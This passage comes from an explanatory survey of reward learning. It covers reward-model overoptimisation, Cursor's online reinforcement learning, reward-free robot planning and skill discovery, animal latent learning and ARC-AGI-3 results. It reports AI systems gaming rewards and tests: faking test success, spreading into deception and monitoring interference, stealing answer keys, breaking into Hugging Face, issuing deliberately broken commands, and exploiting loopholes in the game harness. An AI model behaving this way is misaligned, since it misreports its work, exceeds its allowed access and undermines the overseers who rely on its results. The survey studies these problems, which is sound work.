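Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. (Its square is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.) α sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and β how quickly the errors in the reward model catch up. With an α of 1 and a β of 0.25, chosen for illustration, the results are:

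| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

The answer the small reward model picks from 22,000 is therefore hardly better than the one it picks from six, although the model gives it a much higher score. Gao and colleagues worked out the curve's shape with up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

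Random errors alone would not make the true score fall. Suppose the reward model's errors vary as much as the true quality does, and both follow a bell curve. Answers that score 2 points above the mean are then 1 point better on average, and those that score 4 points above it are 2 points better. True quality still rises with the score, but half as fast. Gao and colleagues think that the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any in the training comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in those comparisons, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, whatever their length. The chatbot then writes answers far longer than any the judges saw, at which point extra length no longer helps.

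Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the fall. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. A penalty for moving away from the original language model, like the one in GRPO, worked no better than stopping training earlier, though the team warned that this result might depend on the settings.

Aouad and colleagues ran a similar experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable improvement grew slowly with more data, roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. Log M fitted the results almost as well in several tests, but M and √M fitted much worse. Their theory also implies that developers should let the chatbot's distance from its original behaviour grow only in proportion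 to log M, so each doubling of the data allows the same small extra change.

In both experiments a model stood in for human judges, so neither could show what happens when people prefer the worse answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap and mention a simulated robot hand trained on human ratings, which learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. The April update probably resembled the robot hand more than the curve. OpenAI's tests correctly showed that users liked the new version, and a reward model trained on a million more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have predicted their approval even better.

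### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

Programming tests are a more objective reward than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but a model can also cheat on them, for example by writing a program that exits and reports success before any test has run. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that had learned such tricks during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that learning to cheat sharply increased other bad behaviour in these models, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

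One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. Cheating then counts as following instructions, so training is less likely to teach the model to break rules. Researchers do not fully understand why this works, and Rogero notes that later work has found gaps in the remedy.

The strength of the wider effect varies between models. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. When the instructions described the tricks but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat under most settings. Other misbehaviour was less consistent. After training, one of the worst models was willing to frame a colleague in 65% of trials, but it misbehaved only about 13% of the time on average across six tests.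 The largest of the four changed little when trained this way.

Golechha and colleagues also found that models penalised for moving away from their original behaviour still cheated, but more often wrote reasoning that described an honest attempt to solve the problem. This would make cheating harder to catch by reading the model's reasoning.

Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic later trained a much larger model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026). In simulated security tests, the model attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key, which it never did before this training. But it seemed well behaved whenever there was no obvious grader, so ordinary safety tests could easily miss the problem.

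### Cheating in 2026

Cheating has become common enough to distort measurements of what models can do. The evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

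| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures reliable. It was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's misconduct, but it would not necessarily be reassured if a future model showed less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

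Models can also look up answers that are already public. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain checked how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Max solved problems in SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software bugs. In 63% of its successes, the model had found the existing fix instead of working one out. This happened during testing, so it does not show that the model was rewarded for the same behaviour in training.

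It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero cites three studies. Two found that they generally do, except for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other, and the third found the opposite. There is stronger evidence that cheating has become more elaborate. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to do better on a test.

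### Learning from what programmers accept

Some companies have learned from users with better results. Cursor, a program for writing code, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor turns these choices into a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for making a suggestion is

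0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion therefore earns a positive reward on average only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. At 40% the average reward is 0.15, and at 10% it is −0.15, so staying silent is better. A reward that only counted acceptances would encourage the model to interrupt constantly.

Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor can release a new version and collect the data for the next training step within two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), but programmers saw far fewer unwanted ones.

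Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the company measured them itself. The first two figures may also share the weakness of OpenAI's A/B test if they resemble what the agent is rewarded for.

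Composer also found two ways to exploit its reward:

- **Broken commands.** Cursor originally discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, which spared it the negative reward. Cursor now counts these examples as failures.
- **Unnecessary questions.** Composer could not lose reward for code it had not written, so it learned to ask the user for clarification instead of making risky edits. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

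Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because people trying to finish their work soon notice it. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That condition is easier to meet for code than for personal advice. A programmer will undo an edit if the program crashes a few hours later, but a user encouraged by a chatbot to leave a job may click thumbs-up long before running out of savings. Some researchers would therefore base rewards on measured outcomes instead of approval.

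Most of Composer's users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Cursor expects its agents to take on longer tasks, and users to return only every few hours or less often. Feedback will then be less frequent, but it will cover a finished piece of work.

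## Agents trained without any reward

Cursor's agents learn from rewards, but an agent can also learn just from what happens after it acts. The cleaning robot, for example, could learn to predict what its camera will see after each turn, without anyone scoring its trips. Someone could then send it to the charging dock by showing it a picture of the dock as its goal.

A person states the task through that picture, but the picture is not a reward, because the robot learned without it. Most systems described as "reward-free" need a person to state the task at some point. Some also compute an intrinsic reward, for example for reaching unfamiliar places, so "reward-free" may only mean that no person supplied the reward.

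### Planning towards a picture: V-JEPA 2-AC

In June 2025, Meta presented V-JEPA 2-AC, a system that controls a robot arm and was trained without any reward. Yann LeCun, who has long argued that machines should learn mostly by observation, helped develop it. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) describes two stages of training.

In the first stage, a network called an encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The program hid parts of each clip, and a second network used the rest to predict the encoder's description of the hidden parts, which is a long list of numbers. Unlike pixels, this description can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, and keep useful ones, such as the path of a moving object. The encoder could have made prediction trivial by describing every clip the same way. To prevent this, the program took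 the correct descriptions from a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

In the second stage, the encoder stayed fixed while a new network learned how a robot's movements change the scene. It used less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public dataset in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. The recordings included failures, and the network received no information about which task the person was attempting or whether it succeeded. Training reduced the error

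|P(zₖ, sₖ, aₖ) − zₖ₊₁|

where zₖ is the description of the current image, sₖ is the position of the gripper, aₖ is its next movement and P is the network's prediction of the next image's description. (The network also sees earlier steps.)

To set a task, a person supplies an image of the desired result. The program looks for the movement a that makes

|P(z, s, a) − z_goal|

as small as possible. It tries 800 random movements, keeps the best, tries 800 more that resemble them, and repeats this for ten rounds. The arm then makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again. World-Gymnast used its video model to train a policy, but V-JEPA 2-AC has no policy and works out every movement afresh, which takes 16 seconds.

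Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that do not appear in the Droid dataset, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with a version of Octo trained to imitate the whole dataset, which also received goal images.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
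| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Small errors caused many of the failures. To grasp the cup, the robot had to put one finger inside the rim, and it sometimes missed. To grasp the box, it had to open its fingers wide enough.

The robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one, although picking and placing should be harder. Chance may explain part of the difference, since each success rate comes from only 20 trials. The robot also had more help with picking and placing. People divided the task into stages by giving it three images, which showed the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. They also decided how long each stage should last, so the program worked towards the first image for four steps, the second for ten and the last for four.

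The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. The model has to infer from the image which way the arm will move, and the robot's base often isn't visible.

### Longer plans from a single image

Planning without intermediate images is harder because each predicted step adds some error to the next, and because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, as it did at the cleaning robot's junctions.

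Meta's successor, RoboJEPA, gets only one goal image, which shows the final result. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes models of up to 8 billion weights, trained on 6,692 hours of robot activity from 12 kinds of robot. The table compares the two largest models with π0.5, the Physical Intelligence model that VLA-Precision started from. The comparison is only a rough guide, because π0.5 received a written instruction instead of an image and had extra training on Droid.

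| Task on the real arm | RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 60% | 67% | 5% |
| Lift it | 30% | 50% | 0% |
| Pick it up and place it elsewhere | 21% | 27% | 53% |

π0.5 did best on the hardest task. Zholus and colleagues suggest that this is because Droid consists mostly of picking and placing, and words such as "lift" rarely appear in its instructions. An image avoids that problem, but someone has to make it. For these tests, the team ran a pre-set robot motion and put the object in the grasping position by hand, then photographed the result. A person who wants a kitchen tidied can't usually photograph the tidy kitchen first.

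Larger models made better plans. In simulation, no model could push an object towards a target until its training had used about 10²² calculations. Extra computation reliably helped models get around an obstacle only when they were trained to predict ten steps ahead instead of two. But the models' prediction errors were already close to the lowest level that Zholus and colleagues expect from the current method and data.

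Other researchers are changing what the model predicts or what it searches over. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which organises its predictions around objects, succeeded in 86.1% of goal-image tasks with a robot arm, compared with 35.2% for the model it built on. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) searches over learned skills instead of single actions. In a maze, a simulated four-legged robot that planned with single actions almost never reached a goal two cells away. With skills, it reached goals one cell away in 71% to 90% of attempts, depending on the world model, but goals four cells away in only 3% to 11%.

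### Practising skills before there is a task

An agent with no goal image can still practise behaving in different ways, in case some of them prove useful later. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, turned this idea into a method called DIAYN. Before each attempt, the program draws a skill number z at random and gives it to the policy as an extra input. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the number from the situations the agent gets into. The agent's intrinsic reward is

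r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct number in situation s, and p(z) is the probability of drawing that number. With 50 skills, p(z) is 0.02. If the discriminator is 80% sure of the right skill, the reward is log(0.8/0.02), or about 3.7. If it has no idea, the reward is 0. The agent and the discriminator therefore both gain when each skill leads somewhere recognisable.

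A simulated two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but it did not learn to walk in a straight line. All these behaviours are easy to tell apart, and the reward measures only that.

The cleaning robot could earn nearly the maximum reward by parking at 50 spots a few centimetres apart in one corner, if the discriminator could distinguish them. DIAYN discourages this by using Soft Actor-Critic's bonus for varied actions. The bonus makes the robot move partly at random, so it would drift between nearby spots, and its skills have to be further apart to stay recognisable. Methods of this kind still often produce simple behaviours that cover little ground.

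METRA instead rewards skills for leading to situations that take a long time to reach. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, train a network φ that places every situation on a map, usually with only a few dimensions. Two situations one step apart in time can be at most one unit apart on the map. Each skill z is a direction on the map, and the reward for moving from s to s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

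Suppose the skill's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a step takes the agent from (10, 4) to (10.5, 4.5) on the map. The reward is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. Over a whole attempt, these rewards add up to the distance covered in the chosen direction. A robot that runs for 200 steps can earn up to 200, but one that waves a leg can never get far on the map because it can return to its old pose within a few steps.

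Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. Only METRA learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid around in varied ways using camera images alone. Methods with an intrinsic reward for novelty did badly even with a simpler ant whose position and joint angles they could read directly. A body with many joints has almost endless new poses, so an agent can collect novelty rewards without going anywhere.

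Because METRA favors skills that reach distant situations, those skills can also be useless for some tasks. If the map has two dimensions, a robot may learn to run in every direction but gain little control over its legs. That would help it reach a door but not press a button beside it. The method also assumes that going somewhere takes about as long as coming back, which is false when an action is hard to reverse, such as dropping a glass.

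Learning the skills does not teach an agent when to use them. For harder tasks, both teams used an ordinary task reward to train a second policy that chose among the skills. DIAYN's ant, for example, received a reward at each of five points it had to visit in a set order. METRA can also head for a goal without further training by choosing the skill that points from the current situation to the goal on its map, but a person has to supply the goal.

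Eysenbach and colleagues also found that an agent learned a new task faster if it started with its best DIAYN skill than if it started from scratch. But they used the task's reward to choose that skill, and they did not count the practice needed to learn the skills. Leaving out that practice is reasonable if it takes negligible time and effort or if the skills are reused for many tasks, but it would be misleading for one robot learning one task.

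### Reaching a goal without a reward

Contrastive reinforcement learning trains an agent to recognise which actions lead to which later situations. Its critic gives a score f(s, a, g) to the chance that action a in situation s will eventually lead to situation g. For each action in its records, the program picks a situation g₁ that really did follow later in the same attempt and mixes it with situations from other attempts. Training then increases

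log [e^f(s, a, g₁) / Σⱼ e^f(s, a, gⱼ)]

which is the log of the probability that the critic assigns to the true outcome. Suppose the cleaning robot turned left and later reached the kitchen. If the critic gives the kitchen a score of 2 and three other rooms a score of 0, its probability for the kitchen is e²/(e² + 3), or 71%. Training raises that figure, and the policy learns to choose actions with a high score for whatever goal it has.

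A failed attempt is as useful as a successful one here, because every attempt produces an outcome the agent can learn from. Picking the true outcome from 256 candidates can also provide up to eight bits of information, while a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per attempt.

*A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) tested an extreme version in which the agent always aimed at one difficult goal while gathering experience. The tests used three simulated robot-arm tasks and a simulated maze. An agent that moved at random never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each arm task or 400,000 at the maze.

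| Task | Average attempts before the first success |
|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 9,329 |
| Get through a spiral maze | 11,724 |
| Put a peg in a hole | 15,895 |

Long before it succeeded, the agent learned to move its hand, then to nudge the object, and then to pick it up. It did better than agents that practised on a range of easier goals chosen by people. It also did better than an agent trained using Soft Actor-Critic with a shaped reward. That agent's reward rose during training, but it rarely reached the goal.

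Liu and colleagues do not know why the method explores so well. They had expected it to fail, because the critic's scores are meaningless until the agent has come close to the goal. The critic's design seems to matter. It turns the situation and action into one list of numbers and the goal into another, then compares the two. Exploration was much less effective when the researchers used a single network that took in the situation, action and goal together. In another test, the agent was given an impossible goal in a maze. It headed for the goal, got stuck and left much of the maze unexplored.

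At one attempt a minute, 15,895 attempts would take a physical robot 11 days, just to succeed once.

Deeper networks can greatly improve the results. Most reinforcement learning uses networks with two to five layers, but Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, used up to 1,024. Going from four layers to as many as 64 multiplied the time the agent spent near its goal in each simulated attempt by two to five for robot arms, by more than 20 in long mazes and by more than 50 in some humanoid tasks. Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With four layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked. With 256, it learned to vault over a wall.

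Depth did not help standard algorithms that learn from rewards, nor did it help when the experience was poor. Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same recorded experience, and the deep one did much better only if another deep network had collected it. They also found little evidence that depth helps in offline learning. The advantage of depth therefore seems to come from a loop in which a better network explores more and then learns from what it finds.

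Calling this learning without rewards is partly a matter of wording. Liu and colleagues note that, when there is a fixed list of possible situations, their aim is mathematically the same as maximising a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. In practice, though, a person only has to supply an example of the goal, and nobody has to write a formula or build a detector that recognises success.

### Language agents that try the wrong button

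A language model that shops online or operates other software often learns by imitating experts. The experts' examples include the right clicks but not what would have happened after a wrong one. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) tests two ways to train an agent, without a reward, on the consequences of actions it tries itself.

The first, implicit world modelling, trains the agent to predict what it will see next. If it enters a date in the wrong format and the website shows an error message, it learns to predict that message. The aim is to increase

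log p(next state | state, action)

The same network later chooses the actions, so it can use what it has learned about their effects.

In self-reflection, the agent compares the result of its own action with the result of the expert's. Suppose a customer wants shoes for less than £40. The expert opens a page for a £35 pair, and the agent tries a £55 pair. The agent writes an explanation of why the expert's choice was better, in this case that it was within the price limit. It then learns to produce that explanation followed by the expert's action.

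Both methods did better than imitation alone in every setting tested, with the same number of training steps. They reduced tool misuse and helped agents do things in the right order. Self-reflection often helped more when the agent's mistakes were logical.

But self-reflection still relies on a judgement of good and bad, because it assumes that the expert's action was better than the agent's. If the agent's action would have worked equally well, the method could still train it to argue against that action. The demonstrations also show the agent what people want done. The method in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* therefore still depends on experts, even though it doesn't need a score for each attempt.

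### What people still chose

The methods differ in how much people decided in advance and in how they stated the task.

| Method | People's choices before or during training | How people stated the task |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Selected videos similar to four existing datasets; steered the robots in the recordings | One to three goal images |
| DIAYN | Set the number of skills | A task reward, after the skills had formed |
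| METRA | Set the size of the map; coloured the floor so that the camera could show where the robot was | A task reward or a goal, after the skills had formed |
| Single-goal learning | Built the simulated task and its starting positions | One example of the goal |
| 1,000-layer networks | Decided which features of a situation count as the goal | A goal for each attempt |
| Early Experience | Collected expert demonstrations | Demonstrations and instructions |

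DIAYN and METRA come closest to learning with no statement of the task, so their skills may not suit any particular task. Eysenbach and colleagues showed this with the ant that had to visit five points. It did better when they restricted the discriminator to the position of the ant's centre of mass. This small hint ruled out skills that differed only in how the ant held its legs.

People have to provide more when the robot is real. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) had a Unitree A1, the robot that learned to walk in 20 minutes, discover its own skills during five hours of practice. Their method, URSA, compresses readings such as joint angles into two numbers and collects up to 4,096 skills for which those numbers differ as much as possible. When the researchers disabled some of the robot's joints, it tried out skills until it found one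 that still worked. URSA did better than the comparison methods in three of five kinds of damage, though with only two runs of each.

Grillotti and colleagues call this discovery "unsupervised", but the word applies only to the two-number scale. The robot had a hand-written reward for moving forwards and staying stable, though some of its skills still hardly moved it. People also defined which postures were safe, chose the readings to compress, and carried the robot back when it left its practice area.

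### Learning without reward in rats and mice

Animals also learn from experiences that bring them no reward. In experiments around 1930, rats explored a maze that contained no food. Once food appeared, they soon ran the maze as well as rats that had always found food there. Psychologists call this latent learning.

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let mice roam a branching maze, where each made about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour. After about ten rewards, a mouse could make a correct ten-bit choice, which is like picking one route out of 1,024. That is about 1,000 times faster than mice learn in standard tests with two options. The mice also learned from exploring between rewards, so the number of rewards understates how much experience they had.

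In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, a follow-up with a maze that could change shape, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) used computer models to work out when the mice learned. The models suggest that much of the learning came before the first reward, as the mice built an internal model of the maze. Mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus, brain regions that scientists often credit with this kind of learning, could also do it, but more slowly, mainly because they explored less efficiently. The reward still mattered because it gave the mice a reason to go to one place rather than another.

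Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, is best known for signalling that a reward was better or worse than expected. Two studies found that it also signals other kinds of surprise. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in rats as the rats learned that one neutral cue predicted another. Dopamine release tracked errors in these predictions as well as in predictions of reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) identified a dopamine signal for how far an action departs from what the animal usually does in that situation, whether or not the action is rewarded. Such a signal could strengthen a habit through repetition alone, even if the habit was no longer useful.

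## Games with no stated goal: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out the task for itself, whereas a robot arm that plans towards a picture needs someone to supply the picture. Zeng, Wang and colleagues point out in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026) that its 135 short video games come with no rules, no stated goal and no shaped reward. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026.

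The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the format. Each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses an action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. The agent isn't told what the colours represent or what the keys do. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

Every game has several levels. The first is deliberately easy, and in one game random play completes it once in 355 attempts. For levels in general, the designers allowed random play at most one success in 10,000 attempts.

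The designers also limited what a player needs to know beforehand. The games rely on general expectations, for example that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or recognisable items such as keys. ARC-AGI-3 therefore draws on most of the knowledge that players in Dubey and colleagues' experiment needed, but not on the kind they managed fairly well without.

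### Counting actions

An agent's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people playing the same game for the first time. For each level, the score is

(h / a)²

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is the human baseline. To set the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game, then ranked those who completed the level by how few actions they used. The baseline is the middle result, or the slower of the two middle results if the number is even. If a person needs 10 actions and the agent needs 100, the agent scores (10/100)², or 1%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%.

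Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%. An agent that beats the baseline on a level can earn slightly more than 100% for it. The extra credit can make up for a slower level but not for an unfinished one.

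Only moves in the game count against the agent's score, so it can think for hours, write programs or plan thousands of imaginary moves without penalty. The test therefore measures sample efficiency, regardless of how much computation the agent uses.

A score of 100% is also better than a typical person would get. The foundation says that people can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

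### From 0.5% to 100% in nine months

The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition. Official scores for commercial models come only from hidden games, which are harder than the public ones.

At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Two months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 attempts by newer models, which had done no better. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) summarises what went wrong. Some agents identified what an action did but did not infer a general rule from it. Others treated the game as if it worked like a familiar one, or finished an early level without learning the rule that later levels required.

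Scores then rose quickly. The table shows official results from two ways of running the models. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
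| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The figure for Opus 5 comes from The Decoder, and those for December from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, compared with about $20 a game for the human testers.

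More reasoning can still lower the total cost. In the standard set-up, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort, at a cost of $48,090, and 62.7% at the highest, at a cost of $26,098. At the highest effort it finished games in fewer actions, so the test needed fewer calls to the model.

### What the agent can remember

The gap between the two columns comes from how much the model could remember. OpenAI investigated it in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had done surprisingly badly. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. It still received its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the software dropped the oldest moves too.

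OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long history instead of deleting the oldest part. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Neither setting adds any information about a game, so the official score was low partly because the model was losing its earlier reasoning and history.

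The Decoder compared this 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI's result came from the easier public games. Chollet accepted that providers may use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

Memory was only part of the problem, though. Astra later scored 99.9% on the harder hidden games with the same two kinds of help, so the model itself must have improved a lot.

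Other set-ups include strategies that people designed for these games, which makes their results harder to interpret. When the foundation tested a Duke University set-up with Opus 4.6, the score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The foundation therefore keeps scores from specialised set-ups off its official leaderboard. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system AVO had raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

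### Writing the rules as a program

An agent can also record what it has learned as a program that simulates the game. This program is a world model, like the one MuZero learns, but written in readable code instead of stored in a network's weights. The agent can test a plan in the simulator first, and those trial moves don't count as moves in the real game.

Zeng and colleagues built Schema, a system that works this way. The agent first decides which coloured cells form objects, then writes code describing how each action changes them and tests the code against what it has seen. Schema scored 99% on the public games with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. When a game scored below 80, the team replayed it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which somewhat inflates these figures.

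Rodionov tested whether the program itself makes the difference. All the agents could write and run code, but their instructions differed. Some only had to keep a written description of the game. Others also had to maintain a simulator. A third group had to simplify the simulator regularly and check it by replaying every recorded move, comparing each predicted screen with the real one cell by cell. The table shows average scores on the 25 public games.

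| Model and reasoning effort | Written description | Simulator | Simplified and checked simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | – | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0% | – | 98.8% |

The simulator alone did not reliably help, and with GPT-5.5 it lowered the score. The checked simulator always did best, but sometimes only narrowly. In the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 tests, it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens (weighted by price) as the written description. A better model or more reasoning often made a larger difference. Each agent played each game only once, so small differences may be due to chance. One agent with the checked simulator scored below 5% on a game that the same design had solved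 perfectly with a weaker setting.

At maximum effort, Sol completed all 183 public levels with just a written description, taking 10,111 actions compared with 17,135 for the human baseline. With the checked simulator, it took 7,758 actions, an average of 42 per level. By comparison, the Atari 100k test allows 100,000 actions per game.

Sol came out after the public games, so it may have been trained on them. Rodionov hid the games' names, but a model could still recognise a game from its appearance. Memorisation explains the differences between set-ups less well, since it could have helped in all of them. On the same public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official software, 38.3% with its reasoning preserved and 96.0% as a coding agent with a written description.

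In Rodionov's earlier experiments, one agent obtained information it was not meant to have, and another apparently started a second copy of the game, where it could practise without its moves counting. Rodionov closed these loopholes before the main study.

Astra did something similar to Schema without special software. ARC Prize found that Astra described game mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves.

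### How the offline entries worked

ARC Prize also runs a competition in which entries must run offline on limited hardware, so they cannot call the largest commercial models. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

Tufa Labs had also won a small preview competition in 2025, with a very different method. Its agent, StochasticGoose, used reinforcement learning to train a small image network to predict which actions would change the screen, then concentrated on those actions. This resembles an intrinsic reward for making something happen, and it does not require knowing the goal. The agent completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%, largely by trying many actions until some combination won. The 2026 scoring heavily penalises trying so many actions.

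By June 2026, Tufa Labs had switched to a language model. Its entry "The Duck", which won ARC Prize's first milestone prize, ran a Qwen model locally and played by writing and running Python code. Adding hand-made tools made the entry worse.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran a compressed Qwen model on a single graphics processor for nine hours. The agent tested each guess about the rules with a short series of moves. It saved the rules it had confirmed, the guesses it had rejected and reusable scripts in files that it could consult after its working memory had filled up.

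Frieder's agent stored everything it learned during play in the files and the model's current context. It did not update its weights on the test games and had no learned policy for exploring. However, one of the selected submissions switched after six hours to weights that had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

Fox and colleagues won first place in the competition's paper track with a related idea. Their agent keeps a complete record of what it saw and did, and searches that record with code. Strands Agents, which used research of this kind, stores the history outside the model and retrieves only the relevant parts. It reports that this used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens than two specialised systems, including Schema, for similar scores.

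### Where the goal comes from

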